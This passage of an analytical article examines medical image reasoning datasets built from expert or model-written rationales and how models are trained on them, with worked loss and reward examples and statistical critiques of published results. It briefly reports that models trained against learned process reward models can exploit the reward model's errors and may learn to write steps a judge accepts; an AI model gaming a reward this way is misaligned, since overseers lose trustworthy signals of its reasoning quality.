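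Another instruction was to remove all references to earlier scans and side views, which makes sense for a model that will see only a single frontal image. But if the radiologist recognised the fluid mainly from the side view, the rewritten rationale states the conclusion without the main evidence for it.

Myronenko and colleagues acknowledge that the longer texts contain noise, including "mild speculation", but assume that variety and volume will make up for it. They describe no clinician review of the rewritten reports.

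### Starting from a published article

Medical journals print images with captions, and the surrounding text often explains what an image shows and why it matters. In *OpenMedReason*, Baghbanzadeh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) built 196,000 records from such figures. After filtering out unclear images and uninformative text, they had GPT-5 mini write a question, the answer options and the correct answer. OctoMed, a medical vision-language model, drafted a rationale from the image, the article text, the question and the answer. GPT-5 mini then removed unsupported claims and put the rest into a fixed order: the type of image and its target, the visible evidence, the interpretation and the answer. Finally, it checked whether every claim had support and whether the answer followed, and the pipeline discarded any rationale that failed.

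OctoMed started from a known answer, as GPT-4.1 did for S-Chain, but also from a human-written account of the evidence, which should prevent many invented details. A more likely error is that the model describes a finding as visible in the image when the article based it on other evidence, such as a biopsy. The editing step is supposed to catch this, but only can if GPT-5 mini interprets the image correctly.

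The other 254,000 records, or 56% of the dataset, come from existing collections of medical image questions. GPT-5 mini wrote their rationales without the source articles. The abstract describes the dataset's rationales as "primarily derived" from scientific articles, but fewer than half of them are.

Automatic verification is also weak because a model that misreads an image once may well misread it again when it checks the result. Even separate models seem to share errors. Sharma and colleagues compared GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and MedGemma 1.5, a medical model from Google, on 604 chest X-rays. The models disagreed with one another 24% of the time on whether the X-ray was normal, but with human readers 44% of the time. For a collapsed lung, the figures were 21% and 34%. For partly deflated lung tissue, however, the models disagreed more with one another (53%) than with people (38%). Still,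 agreement between models is not a reliable substitute for agreement with a radiologist, and GPT-5 mini is even less independent when it checks text it has just edited.

Baghbanzadeh and colleagues had one internist review 100 randomly chosen cases. The internist judged the answer correct and the reasoning faithful to the image's context in all 100. With no failures in a sample of 100, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, or nearly 6,000 of the 196,000 article-based records. Even a 3% failure rate would be very good for a dataset of this size.

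However, the "context" here is the caption and article text, and it is easier to check a rationale against text than against an image. With a single reviewer, agreement between reviewers also can't be measured. Baghbanzadeh and colleagues' conclusion is about the 1,500 questions in their test set, so the estimate for the training records is only rough.

### Starting from the outlines of the organs

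A CT scan records how strongly each small block of the body absorbs X-rays, so a computer can use it to simulate an ordinary X-ray image. For each point in the image, it follows a ray through the body and applies the Beer–Lambert law:

I = I₀ × exp(−(μ₁d₁ + μ₂d₂ + … + μₙdₙ))

Here I₀ is the ray's initial intensity, I is its final intensity, μ is a block's absorption and d is the length of the ray's path through that block. *Citrus-V* projects the organ outlines in the same way to get each organ's shadow and a box around it.

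Software draws the outlines, a junior annotator discards gross failures, and a senior radiologist approves or corrects the rest. Any mistake they miss carries through the projection into the box.

A language model rewrites the CT report, drops details that an X-ray can't show and links each remaining sentence to a box. GPT-5 uses the sentences and boxes to write reasoning that moves from one structure to the next, for example from the ribs to the lungs to the heart, and cites the boxes. Real X-rays have no matching CT scan, so a detector trained on the simulated images predicts their boxes, and GPT-5 combines these with the radiologist's report. The predicted boxes can be wrong, especially where real X-rays look different from simulated ones.

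Most of the boxes mark anatomy. A correct box around the right lung doesn't show where in the lung the opacity is, so the link between sentence and image is fairly coarse.

*Citrus-V* also argues for using CT reports, because CT can distinguish tuberculosis from bacterial pneumonia, while the two often look almost identical on an X-ray. Training on CT-based descriptions is supposed to force the model to find subtle signs in the X-ray and so to hallucinate less. It seems at least as likely to make the model hallucinate more, because the model learns to name a cause even when the X-ray doesn't show it.

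### What experts change in a draft

A dataset can be labeled "expert-verified" even if experts haven't read most of it. *OphReason-Vision Dataset* applies the label to all 15,418 of its rationales about eye disease. The model Intern-S1 wrote the rationales and then scored them for correctness, consistency, completeness and clarity. Three ophthalmologists reviewed only the 18% flagged as difficult, which is about 2,800 if the percentage refers to the final dataset. The reported kappa of 0.82 measures their agreement on those rationales. Only Intern-S1 checked the other 12,600 or so individually, although experts had reviewed 500 samples to help set the pass mark.

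The dataset's difficulty score makes this worse. The score is 1 − P(answer | input), so a case counts as easy if a base model assigns the correct answer a high probability, regardless of whether the rationale is sound. If the same score was used to select cases for the ophthalmologists, they would not have seen an invented haemorrhage in the rationale for an easy case.

Few studies report how much reviewers change rationales. The best figures come from *Building a Human-Verified Clinical Reasoning Dataset via a Human-LLM Hybrid Pipeline* (Ding, Bian and colleagues, 2025), whose dataset, HVCR, consists of Chinese medical exam questions without images. DeepSeek-R1 wrote explanations for 3,621 questions and used them to generate about ten times as many new ones. Experts left 25,989 of 32,071 rationales (81%) unchanged, modified 5,258 (16%) and discarded 824 (3%).

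The 81% probably overstates how good the drafts were. Of the 36,213 original question-answer pairs, 34,062 passed a first human review. DeepSeek-R1 then tried each question again, up to five times, and failed every time on 1,991. Ding and colleagues describe sending these to an expert panel, but 34,062 − 1,991 is exactly 32,071, so the hardest questions seem to be missing from the count. At most 72% of all the original drafts came through unchanged.

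Even an exact revision rate wouldn't show how good the final rationales are. Suppose reviewers revise 190 of 1,000 drafts, a rate of 19%. If 200 drafts were flawed, the reviewers caught 95% of them and missed 10. If 380 were flawed, they caught half and missed 190.

Which case is closer to the truth depends partly on whether a fluent draft biases the reviewer, and direct evidence on this seems to be missing. A simple test would be to plant known errors in some drafts and count how many the reviewers find. Researchers could also have some experts write their own rationale before seeing the model's, then compare their corrections with those of experts who saw the draft first.

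Reading a model's draft probably biases the reviewer somewhat, particularly with images. If the draft mentions fluid on the left, the reviewer looks there to confirm it. But if the model missed a small nodule at the top of the right lung, the reviewer has to read the whole image to find it, which takes away much of the time saved. Workload also matters, since the single physician who reviewed Step-CoT would have needed almost 200 hours to read its roughly 70,000 steps at ten seconds each.

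### A blinded comparison of human and model rationales

Sharma and colleagues compared human and model rationales for 300 chest X-rays from different patients, half normal and half abnormal. The human rationales came from CheXthought. GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and MedGemma 1.5 wrote rationales for the same images in the same structured format. Three senior radiologists who hadn't worked on the dataset scored all the rationales from 1 to 5, with the writers' names removed and the order shuffled for each case.

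| | Human | GPT 5.2 | MedGemma 1.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness of findings | 4.67 | 4.25 | 4.17 | 4.03 |
| Support for conclusions | 4.84 | 4.37 | 3.99 | 4.26 |
| Factual accuracy | 4.88 | 4.19 | 4.12 | 3.83 |
| Location | 4.88 | 3.79 | 4.34 | 3.50 |
| Overall | 4.81 | 4.14 | 4.13 | 3.89 |

The human rationales scored highest on every measure. Sharma and colleagues report that the gaps between human and model rationales were largest in factual accuracy and location. That matches the results for the two general-purpose models, but MedGemma's largest gap (0.85 points) was in how well its observations supported its conclusions, and location was one of its better measures.

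The scoring guide's examples of errors that earn the lowest score include reporting a catheter that isn't there, placing an opacity on the wrong side of the chest, reporting no fluid when there is an obvious pool of it, and going from "no effusion" to "suspected effusion" within one rationale.

The general-purpose models scored much lower for location on abnormal images than on normal ones. GPT 5.2 fell from 4.20 to 3.42, and Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.07 to 2.96. MedGemma rose from 4.03 to 4.62. An average over both kinds of image therefore understates how often the general-purpose models misplaced the abnormality. GPT 5.2 also wrote the synthetic training rationales in the same study, so those probably contain many misplaced findings too.

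The comparison was uneven because the human readers had the original radiology report, while the models had only the image. The report probably helped the humans most on completeness and factual accuracy. Its effect on location is less clear, though reports usually name the side and the part of the lung. A fairer test would have the readers finish their rationales before seeing the report.

The blinding may not have been complete either. Transcribed speech and model prose read differently, so a radiologist who has seen a few of each could probably guess which is which. Sharma and colleagues call the raters' agreement high, but the share of scores that matched to within one point ranged from 98% down to 45%, which is low for a five-point scale.

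The human rationales' score of 4.67 for completeness is also a little odd, given that CheXthought's annotators left out most of the consolidations and lung lesions in the original reports. The raters may have considered some of those findings not visible or not important, or they may have been lenient towards text that sounded like a colleague's. The human rationales were very likely better than the models', but by how much is uncertain.

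### Whether newer models have closed the gap

The models that wrote these rationales are now generations old, and newer ones read medical images considerably better. Radiology's Last Exam is a benchmark of difficult cases chosen to challenge specialists. In November 2025, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Singh, 2025) reported that Gemini 3.0 Pro diagnosed 51% of the cases correctly, compared with 45% for radiology trainees and 83% for qualified radiologists. Two months earlier, every major model had scored below the trainees.

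The second version of the test has 200 cases and also takes account of confidence, which models rate from 0 to 4. Models can also answer "I don't know". According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points and the best of 16 models scored 758. The models tested included recent ones such as Anthropic's Claude Fable. The best model reached 77% of the radiologists' score, compared with 61% for Gemini 3.0 Pro on the first version, but the two scoring systems are too different for this comparison to measure progress. Radiologists were still ahead on hard cases, and many models gave wrong answers with full confidence.

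Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven frontier systems on 32 real patient cases and had experts grade all 224 results. They found that the models stop reading an image at the first finding, a mistake radiologists also make and call satisfaction of search. A rationale written this way can be accurate in every sentence and still miss a second abnormality, which a reviewer working from the draft is likely to miss as well. The cases are few and deliberately unusual, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens with routine scans.

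*Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026) found that frontier models can now judge effectively whether the anatomy in two medical images lines up. Smaller models trained for the task did as well or better on the kinds of images they had trained on, but much less well on new kinds. Judging alignment is an easier spatial task than finding a lesion and drawing a box around it, so this is only indirect evidence that current models would misplace fewer boxes than GPT-4.1 did.

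The gap in diagnosis has therefore narrowed since 2025, but it hasn't closed on difficult cases. It is unknown whether the gap in written rationales has narrowed as much, because radiologists did not rate full rationales from current models alongside human ones in any of these newer tests.

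## How a model is trained on reasoning steps

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce its training rationales, whoever wrote them. The procedure doesn't distinguish a doctor's observation from a lesion that GPT-4.1 made up, and it makes the model more likely to write either. Expert verification can therefore help at this stage only by improving the training text. Some developers add training signals that link the text to part of the image or score the steps that the model writes on its own.

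### Learning to reproduce the record

In S-Chain, the model receives the image and a question about the disease, and has to write the box, the description, the grade and the diagnosis in that order. If we group the token probabilities by step, the probability of the whole record is:

P(Y | I, Q) = P(box | I, Q) × P(description | I, Q, box) × P(grade | I, Q, box, description) × P(diagnosis | I, Q, box, description, grade)

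Le-Duc and colleagues minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of this probability, added up token by token:

L = −Σ log P(yₜ* | I, Q, y₁*, …, yₜ₋₁*)

The asterisks mark the doctors' tokens. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model assigned it a probability of 1, and adds more as that probability falls.

Suppose the record for the invented patient has 44 tokens, counting the grade and the diagnosis as one each. Early in training, the loss might look like this:

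| Step | Tokens | Probability of each correct token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 12 | 0.5 | 8.32 |
| Description | 30 | 0.8 | 6.69 |
| Grade | 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis | 1 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| Total | 44 | | 16.62 |

The diagnosis makes up less than 6% of the loss, although the model gives it a probability well below 1. Raising the probability of every description token from 0.80 to 0.83 would lower the loss by 1.10, more than raising the probability of the diagnosis to 1 would.

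The diagnosis term is as large as in answer-only training, and the other terms may teach the model to notice things that help with the diagnosis. But all the terms adjust the same model, and some have little to do with medicine. If doctors write "moderately widened" half the time and "moderate widening" the other half, even a model that reads the scan perfectly can do no better than give each phrase a probability of 0.5. The loss also depends only on the probability of the correct digits, not on how far the box is from the correct position, so a box that is one pixel off can add as much to the loss as a box on the wrong side of the brain.

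### When the model continues from its own steps

During training, the model predicts each token from the doctors' preceding tokens, even where it would have written something else. This method, called teacher forcing, is efficient because the software can score every token of a record at once, but it doesn't train the model to recover from its own mistakes.

Suppose a model places the box correctly on 70% of slices. It describes the slice correctly 90% of the time after a correct box and 40% of the time after a wrong one. Its diagnosis is right 95% of the time after a correct description and 40% of the time after a wrong one. When the model is given the doctors' steps, as in training, 95% of its diagnoses are right. When it has to produce the steps itself, it gets 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 75% of the descriptions right, and 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 81% of the diagnoses. Le-Duc and colleagues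 show real cases in which a misplaced box is followed by a flawed description and a wrong diagnosis.

Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Failure Cascades*, looked for this pattern in four models that answered open-ended questions about medical images. They had GPT-5-mini judge each sentence of the models' reasoning and recorded the position of the first invalid sentence. The earlier it appeared, the more often the final answer was wrong. Among the wrong answers, an early invalid sentence also tended to be followed by a larger share of invalid sentences after it.

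Jung and colleagues conclude that early errors cause the later ones, but their evidence for this is weaker than it looks. A difficult image could cause both a bad first step and a wrong answer, without one causing the other. The judge also counted a step as valid if it mentioned the correct answer or a finding needed to reach it, so reasoning that leads to a wrong answer is almost by definition more likely to fail. A better test would be to insert an error into sound reasoning and see what the model writes next.

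### Tying the description to the region

The cross-entropy loss does not require the model to base its description on the part of the image inside the box. Le-Duc and colleagues therefore tried two additional losses on ExGra-Med, a medical vision-language model.

For the first, they average the model's internal representation of the description into a single list of numbers, c. They then compare c with the representations of the image tokens, each of which covers a small patch of the scan. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones:

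L_region = max(0, m + average similarity of c to tokens outside the box − average similarity of c to tokens inside it)

The margin m is how much higher the average similarity should be for tokens inside the region than for those outside it. If m is 0.2 and the average similarities are 0.30 inside and 0.25 outside, the loss is 0.2 + 0.25 − 0.30 = 0.15. Training then increases the description's similarity to the region and reduces its similarity to the rest of the image until the difference reaches 0.2.

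The second loss compares descriptions with one another. For a slice a and another slice p with the same disease label, it is:

L_disease = −log [exp(s(a, p)/τ) / Σ exp(s(a, b)/τ)]

Here s is the similarity of two descriptions, the sum runs over all the other slices b in the batch, and τ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. For example, a batch might contain two slices labelled mild and one labelled no dementia, with τ set to 0.1. If the first mild slice's description is equally similar to the other two, its loss is 0.69. If the similarities are 0.6 to the other mild slice and 0.4 to the slice without dementia, the loss falls to 0.13.

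Neither loss measures whether a description is true. "The hippocampus is shrunken" and "the hippocampus is normal" could both be close to the image tokens for the hippocampus. The disease loss might even make the reasoning less faithful, because it trains the model to encode the disease in the description. A model could do this by predicting a diagnosis first and then describing the scan to match.

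With both losses and some additional fine-tuning, accuracy rose from 60.4% to 62.5%, and F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, rose from 59.6 to 61.7. Le-Duc and colleagues call these gains modest. The gains are also uncertain because the 1,542 test slices come from only nine patients, or about 171 per patient. The 2.1-point accuracy gain is about 32 slices, so better results on a single patient could account for all of it. Some of the gain may also come from the extra fine-tuning, since Le-Duc and colleagues give no result for it without the new losses. Accuracy and F1 both measure diagnosis, so they don't show whether the descriptions became better grounded, which was the purpose of the change.

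### A label for every step

Fan and colleagues trained their own Step-CoT networks on labels instead of sentences. The network picks an answer from a fixed set for each of the seven questions, so each step contributes one classification to the loss, however long its explanation is. This removes the imbalance between the description and the diagnosis, but the network's reasoning is then a list of seven answers instead of a written rationale.

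The method uses two networks, a teacher and a smaller student. The teacher represents the seven questions as points in a graph, with an eighth point as a memory. At each step, it calculates how much the points should draw on one another, combines the current question with the memory and picks an answer. It then stores that answer in the memory for later steps.

The student uses only the image. Its loss for each step has three parts:

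L_student = L_label + α × L_teacher + β × L_relations

The first part compares the student's answer with the correct label. The second compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's, which carry more information than a label. If the teacher gives a 60% probability to pneumonia and 30% to partly deflated lung tissue, the student learns that the X-ray looks somewhat like both. The third part encourages the student to treat X-rays as similar when the teacher does. The weights α and β set how much imitating the teacher counts.

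The teacher diagnosed 78.3% of the test cases correctly and the student 77.5%. Without the memory that passes answers from step to step, the teacher's accuracy fell to 65.5%. Accuracy overstates performance here because more than half of the X-rays are normal. Sensitivity, the share of actual cases that a network detects, was only 46.0% for the teacher and 41.8% for the student.

Fan and colleagues also compared the networks with a clinician on 200 cases. The teacher's diagnoses matched the labels 79.8% of the time and the clinician's 73.1%. This doesn't show that the teacher reads X-rays better, because DeepSeek-R1 had extracted the labels from reports and the teacher had trained on thousands of labels made in the same way. The teacher presumably learned patterns in DeepSeek-R1's labelling as well as how to diagnose.

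The most useful result comes from 985 X-rays in ChestX-ray8, a separate public collection. BiomedCLIP, an existing medical image model, scored 33.6% without training on the steps and 39.4% with it. The teacher scored 40.3% and the student 39.1%. The teacher's lead over the step-trained BiomedCLIP fell from about five points on Step-CoT's own test cases to 0.9 points on this new data, so the benefit of training on steps held up better than the benefit of the teacher's special design.

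### Where step-level training came from

The idea of predicting clinical findings before a diagnosis is older than vision-language models that write rationales. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), a network first predicted clinical concepts from knee X-rays and then used only those concepts to grade osteoarthritis. Because the grade depended on the stated concepts, a doctor could correct one and get a new grade. This restriction can reduce accuracy somewhat. In *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (2026), Harmanani, Long and colleagues measured how well networks ranked malignant breast ultrasound images above benign ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. One network scored 91.8 with a strict bottleneck and 93.5 without it. Their own system scored 94.2 by learning the concepts and the diagnosis side by side, with added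 text based on clinical guidelines. But it predicts cancer directly from image features, and a separate language model writes the explanation afterwards, so the prediction is not guaranteed to depend on the stated findings.

Scoring individual reasoning steps comes largely from mathematics. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) collected 800,000 human judgements of individual solution steps. Training on these worked much better than training on final answers alone, and the resulting model solved 78% of a sample of problems from MATH, a difficult benchmark. Later work replaced the human judges. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) labels a step by having a model continue from it several times and checking whether the continuations reach the correct answer. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a checker to judge every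 step but rewards it only for its verdict on the outcome. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its step labels from Lean, a program that checks proofs.

Medicine has no equivalent of Lean, and labelling steps by whether their continuations reach the right answer would work badly for a task like S-Chain's. With three possible dementia labels, a random guess is right a third of the time, so many continuations from a false step would still end in the right diagnosis.

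### Rewarding the steps

In supervised fine-tuning, the model copies a text. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own and receives a score, or reward. Many recent medical models use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several responses to the same question. The software compares each response's reward R with the rest of the group:

A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

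Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage, A, and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, whereas a process reward also scores the reasoning steps.

A different team from the one behind Step-CoT, Fan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ChestX-Reasoner*, trained a chest X-ray model with this reward:

R = R_format + R_answer + R_factuality

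The first two terms check the layout of the response and the final answer. The factuality term scores the generated steps against findings from the radiologist's report. The model was trained first with supervised fine-tuning on reasoning drawn from reports, then with GRPO. This order makes sense because reinforcement learning can only strengthen reasoning that the model already sometimes produces.

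Suppose the model writes four responses in the right format. Two have the correct answer, with factuality scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and two have a wrong answer, with scores of 0.6 and 0.2.

| Response | A with outcome reward only | A with factuality added |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, mostly true steps (0.9) | +1.00 | +1.38 |
| Correct answer, mostly false steps (0.3) | +1.00 | +0.46 |
| Wrong answer, steps partly true (0.6) | −1.00 | −0.61 |
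| Wrong answer, mostly false steps (0.2) | −1.00 | −1.23 |

The outcome reward alone is the same for sound reasoning and a lucky guess. Adding the factuality term gives sound reasoning a higher reward, but the lucky guess still has a positive advantage, A. GRPO normally applies A to every token of a response, so training also makes the false steps more probable.

The measured gain from the process reward was small. RadRScore, Fan, Liang and colleagues' own measure of reasoning quality, rose from 0.512 with an outcome-only reward to 0.525 with the process reward. Factuality is part of both RadRScore and the reward, so the model was partly trained on the measure used to evaluate it. The comparison also changed the data used for reinforcement learning, so the reward may not explain all of the difference. The effect on diagnostic accuracy appears only in a chart. The reasoning drawn from reports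 isn't always sound either, since in one published training example it contradicts the answer it is supposed to support.

Jung and colleagues tried to avoid treating all tokens alike. When the final answer is wrong, their method multiplies the penalty for an invalid step by exp(1 − (k − 1)/(K − 1)), where k is the position of the step and K is the number of steps. An invalid first step therefore gets about 2.7 times the penalty of an invalid last step. Valid steps in the same response get a positive signal. When the final answer is correct, the method adjusts nothing, so a false step on the way to a correct diagnosis gets no extra penalty, which is a serious omission if a doctor relies on the explanation.

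Training with the new method reduced the share of responses whose first failure came early from 58.6% to 13.4%. Ordinary GRPO reduced it to 21.6%, and the new method's average accuracy was only 0.4 to 1.1 points higher than ordinary GRPO's. If early errors were the main cause of wrong answers, one would expect a larger gain in accuracy. GPT-5-mini used the same criteria to give the rewards and to count the failures, so the model may only have learned to write steps that GPT-5-mini accepts.

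GPT-5-mini judged the steps against reference rationales from MedThink, an existing dataset. Jung and colleagues call these rationales expert-annotated, but *S-Chain* describes them in its comparison table as semi-automatic with human checking, so they would count as expert-checked at most.

A process reward can also help when no expert has checked the reference. *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision* (Gulluk and Gevaert, 2026) used two vision-language models to write reasoning for six sets of medical image questions. DeepSeek-R1, which can't process images, judged the steps. Gulluk and Gevaert then rewarded a small model for writing similar steps, using an alignment method that allows the two texts to have different numbers of steps. Mean accuracy was 59.8% after supervised fine-tuning, 65.9% with rewards for format and the correct answer, and 68.9% with the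 similarity reward added. Reinforcement learning with only the format reward gave 59.4%, so extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement.

However, the similarity reward treats the final answer as the last step, so part of the gain may come from extra credit for answers close to the correct one. The result also provides little evidence about whether the steps are true, because the reward compares sentences by their numerical representations, which are often close for opposite statements such as "the heart is enlarged" and "the heart is not enlarged".

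*Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a reward for locating anatomical regions correctly and says this anchors every diagnostic claim in visual evidence. That goes too far, since a correctly placed box doesn't prove that the model based its diagnosis on the region inside it.

### Checking sentences after generation

Developers can leave the report-writing model unchanged and train a second model to check its sentences. In mathematics, such a checker is called a process reward model. In *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports*, Thomas, Varma and colleagues (2025) describe one they built for chest X-ray reports. It estimates the probability that each sentence is correct, given the reason for the scan, other clinical context and the sentences before it.

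The checker is not given the X-ray. It can learn which statements the report-writing model MAIRA-2 tends to get wrong, and which fit badly with the rest of the report, but it can't check the image for the fluid that a sentence mentions. Its training labels are also rough. An automatic tool, RadNLI, marked a sentence as correct if it followed from the radiologist's report, so a true statement that the radiologist left out counts as an error. RadNLI is also right only about 80% of the time on its own test set.

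Even so, the checker did slightly better than ReXTrust, which uses MAIRA-2's internal activations. Given one correct and one incorrect sentence, the checker would rank the correct one higher 83.4% of the time, compared with 81.9% for ReXTrust, although the margins of error overlap. On reports from CheXagent-8B, a model that neither method had trained on, the checker scored 72.9% and ReXTrust scored 41.1%, which is worse than chance. A checker that uses only text is therefore easier to apply to other report-writing models.

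Thomas and colleagues then used the scores to filter reports. Discarding the worst-scoring 10% raised F1-CheXbert, which measures whether a generated report names the same findings as the radiologist's, from 0.329 to 0.344. They also had MAIRA-2 write 128 reports for each X-ray and kept one. Choosing the report with the highest average score gave an F1-CheXbert of 0.308, below the 0.329 for unfiltered reports, though the two experiments may not have generated their reports in the same way. F1-CheXbert rose to 0.357 when they first grouped reports with the same findings and added up the scores in each group. This is much like a vote among the 128 reports, so the checker's scores probably account for only part of the improvement.

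*VeriGate* (2026) warns that process reward models are learned, so they can be biased, and the models they train can learn to exploit their errors. This risk remains even when the reward model has access to the image. *Grounding the Score* (2026) points out that a single score for a step combines two kinds of error, misreading the image and drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Its method lists the visual claims behind each step, compares them with evidence that a model extracts separately from the image, and adjusts the step's score based on how well they match. For the invented patient, "moderately widened choroid fissure" is a claim about the image, while "grade 2" follows from the claims and the scale. If the fissure is actually normal, the grade can follow logically from the claims and still be wrong. The separate check would catch this only if the model extracting the evidence reads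 the fissure correctly.

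## Expert and synthetic supervision compared on the same images

To test directly whether expert steps are worth having, researchers can train copies of one model on the same images, some with expert rationales and some with synthetic ones, and compare the copies on new patients. Only Le-Duc and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues seem to have done this with medical images. Both found that expert rationales worked better, but in both studies the expert and synthetic rationales also differed in ways other than who wrote them.

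### Three ways to train on S-Chain

Le-Duc and colleagues trained each model on the dementia label alone, on GPT-4.1's steps followed by the label, and on the doctors' steps followed by the label. The 1,542 test slices came from patients who were not in the training set. Exact scores are available for two of the three versions:

| Model | Accuracy, label only | Accuracy, doctors' steps | Gain | F1, label only | F1, doctors' steps |
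|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExGra-Med | 49.4% | 60.4% | 11.0 | 46.9 | 59.6 |
| LLaVA-Med | 46.8% | 55.7% | 8.9 | 43.2 | 53.0 |
| MedGemma | 45.9% | 59.4% | 13.5 | 42.1 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 50.5% | 55.0% | 4.5 | 45.6 | 49.4 |
| InternVL2.5 | 50.5% | 53.4% | 2.9 | 47.6 | 48.8 |

A model that answered "no dementia" every time would score 36.4%, so none of these models is close to being useful in a clinic. The first three are medical models, and they gained much more than the other two, which are general-purpose. Le-Duc and colleagues report a gain of 10–15% over label-only training, but the gains in the table average 8.2 points and only two of the five reach 10.

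The accuracies with GPT-4.1's steps appear only in charts. According to the text, the doctors' steps did better by "4-5%", which presumably means percentage points. If the gap was 4.5 points for each of the three medical models, GPT-4.1's steps raised accuracy over the label alone by about 4 to 9 points, between half and two thirds of the gain from the doctors' steps. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having steps at all, even steps with misplaced boxes and invented lesions.

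One possible reason flawed steps help is that the training and test sets differ in how common each diagnosis is. Only 13% of the training slices have moderate dementia, compared with 36% of the test slices, so a model trained on labels alone may learn to answer "moderate" too rarely. Describing the slice first could reduce that bias even if the description is partly wrong. This is a guess, and checking it would require a breakdown of the results by diagnosis.

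The gap between the two kinds of steps was much larger for the boxes. After training on the doctors' steps, ExGra-Med produced boxes that had a mean IoU of 25.3% with the doctors' boxes, compared with 4.3% after training on GPT-4.1's steps. LLaVA-Med's figures were 23.3% and 4.2%. For scale, two 40-by-40-pixel boxes have an IoU of 25% when one is shifted 24 pixels sideways from the other, and about 4% when it is shifted 37 pixels. The models therefore learned roughly where to place the boxes from the doctors' steps, but hardly at all from GPT-4.1's.

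The descriptions differed less. BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts, rose from 73.7 to 77.7 for ExGra-Med, and BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, rose from 17.9 to 28.4. The doctors also wrote the reference texts, so a model trained on their phrasing had an advantage on both measures, even if its descriptions were no more accurate. Nobody with medical training rated the models' descriptions, although the study's main claim is about the quality of the reasoning.

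### Nine test patients

With only nine test patients, the 1,542 slices provide far less information than 1,542 patients would. If a model misjudges one patient's brain, it will probably misjudge most of that patient's slices. A standard formula estimates how many independent images the slices are worth:

n_effective = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of slices, m is the number per patient (about 171), and ρ is the within-patient correlation. At a ρ of 0, two slices from one patient are no more likely to be both right or both wrong than slices from different patients. At 1, a model gets either all of a patient's slices right or all of them wrong. For an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / n_effective):

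| Correlation | Equivalent independent images | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,542 | 1.2 points |
| 0.1 | 86 | 5.3 points |
| 0.5 | 18 | 11.6 points |
| 1 | 9 | 16.3 points |

The true correlation is unknown, but 0.5 wouldn't be surprising because neighbouring slices look alike and mostly have the same label. At 0.5, the 95% interval around ExGra-Med's 60.4% would run from about 37% to 83%.

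This exaggerates the uncertainty about the comparison, because both versions of a model were tested on the same slices. A patient whose scans are hard to read lowers both scores, and only slices that one version gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference between them. Suppose the version with the doctors' steps is the only one to get 12% of the slices right, and the version with GPT-4.1's steps is the only one to get another 7.5% right. The difference is 4.5 points. With a correlation of 0.1, its standard error is about 4.8 points, compared with 7.5 if each version had been tested on its own set of nine patients. The relevant correlation is also that of the differences, which may well be lower than that of the scores.

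Even so, a 4.5-point lead would be only about one standard error under these assumptions, which is weak evidence. ExGra-Med's 11-point gain over label-only training would be closer to two standard errors.

Publishing the difference for each of the nine patients would help show whether chance could explain the result. If the doctors' steps did better on all nine, that would be hard to attribute to chance, because a result that one-sided would occur only 0.4% of the time if the two versions were equally good. A split of seven to two or more uneven would occur 18% of the time. Le-Duc and colleagues don't report these differences, confidence intervals or repeated training runs.

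Training on the doctors' steps beat label-only training in all five models, but these results aren't independent, because the models were all trained on the same 55 patients and tested on the same nine. If the doctors' steps happened to suit those nine patients, they could have helped every model.

### Other explanations for the S-Chain gains

The nine test patients have 11 dementia labels, so at least one patient has slices with different labels. Such labels seem to describe how a slice looks. If the doctors who described the slices also decided these labels, their descriptions would predict them. Part of the advantage of the doctors' steps could then come from the model learning to agree with these particular doctors. Scoring each patient against the original Clinical Dementia Rating would avoid this problem.

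The training settings also differed for Qwen2.5-VL. The label-only version trained for three passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.00001, while the version with steps trained for six passes at five times that rate. The 4.5-point gain therefore can't be credited to the steps alone, although the difference isn't necessarily unfair, since longer targets may need more training. InternVL2.5, which has just one published set of settings, gained only 2.9 points.

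Another experiment in the same paper suggests how easily these scores change. Le-Duc and colleagues added five passages from a medical reference collection to each question. They searched for the passages by disease name and imaging term, so the passages seem to have been the same for every slice, with no information about a particular brain. In the models trained with the doctors' steps, the change in accuracy ranged from −2.7 points (MedGemma) to +5.8 points (Qwen2.5-VL). General knowledge about dementia may have helped a little. But if adding the same text to every question can change accuracy by five points, a gap of 4 to 5 points between two sets of rationales in a single run is not very convincing.

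I would expect the gap in the boxes to survive a better test, since it is so large and appears in both models.

### Four training sets for one chest X-ray model

Sharma and colleagues trained four versions of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a general-purpose model, on the same chest X-rays with the same settings. One version was trained on CheXthought's human rationales together with the cursor traces, one on the human rationales alone, one on the original radiology reports, and one on rationales generated by GPT 5.2. They tested the models on 300 X-rays from each of two outside collections, NIH ChestX-ray14 and MIMIC-CXR, half of them normal. They also tested MedGemma 1.5 on the same X-rays without any of this training.

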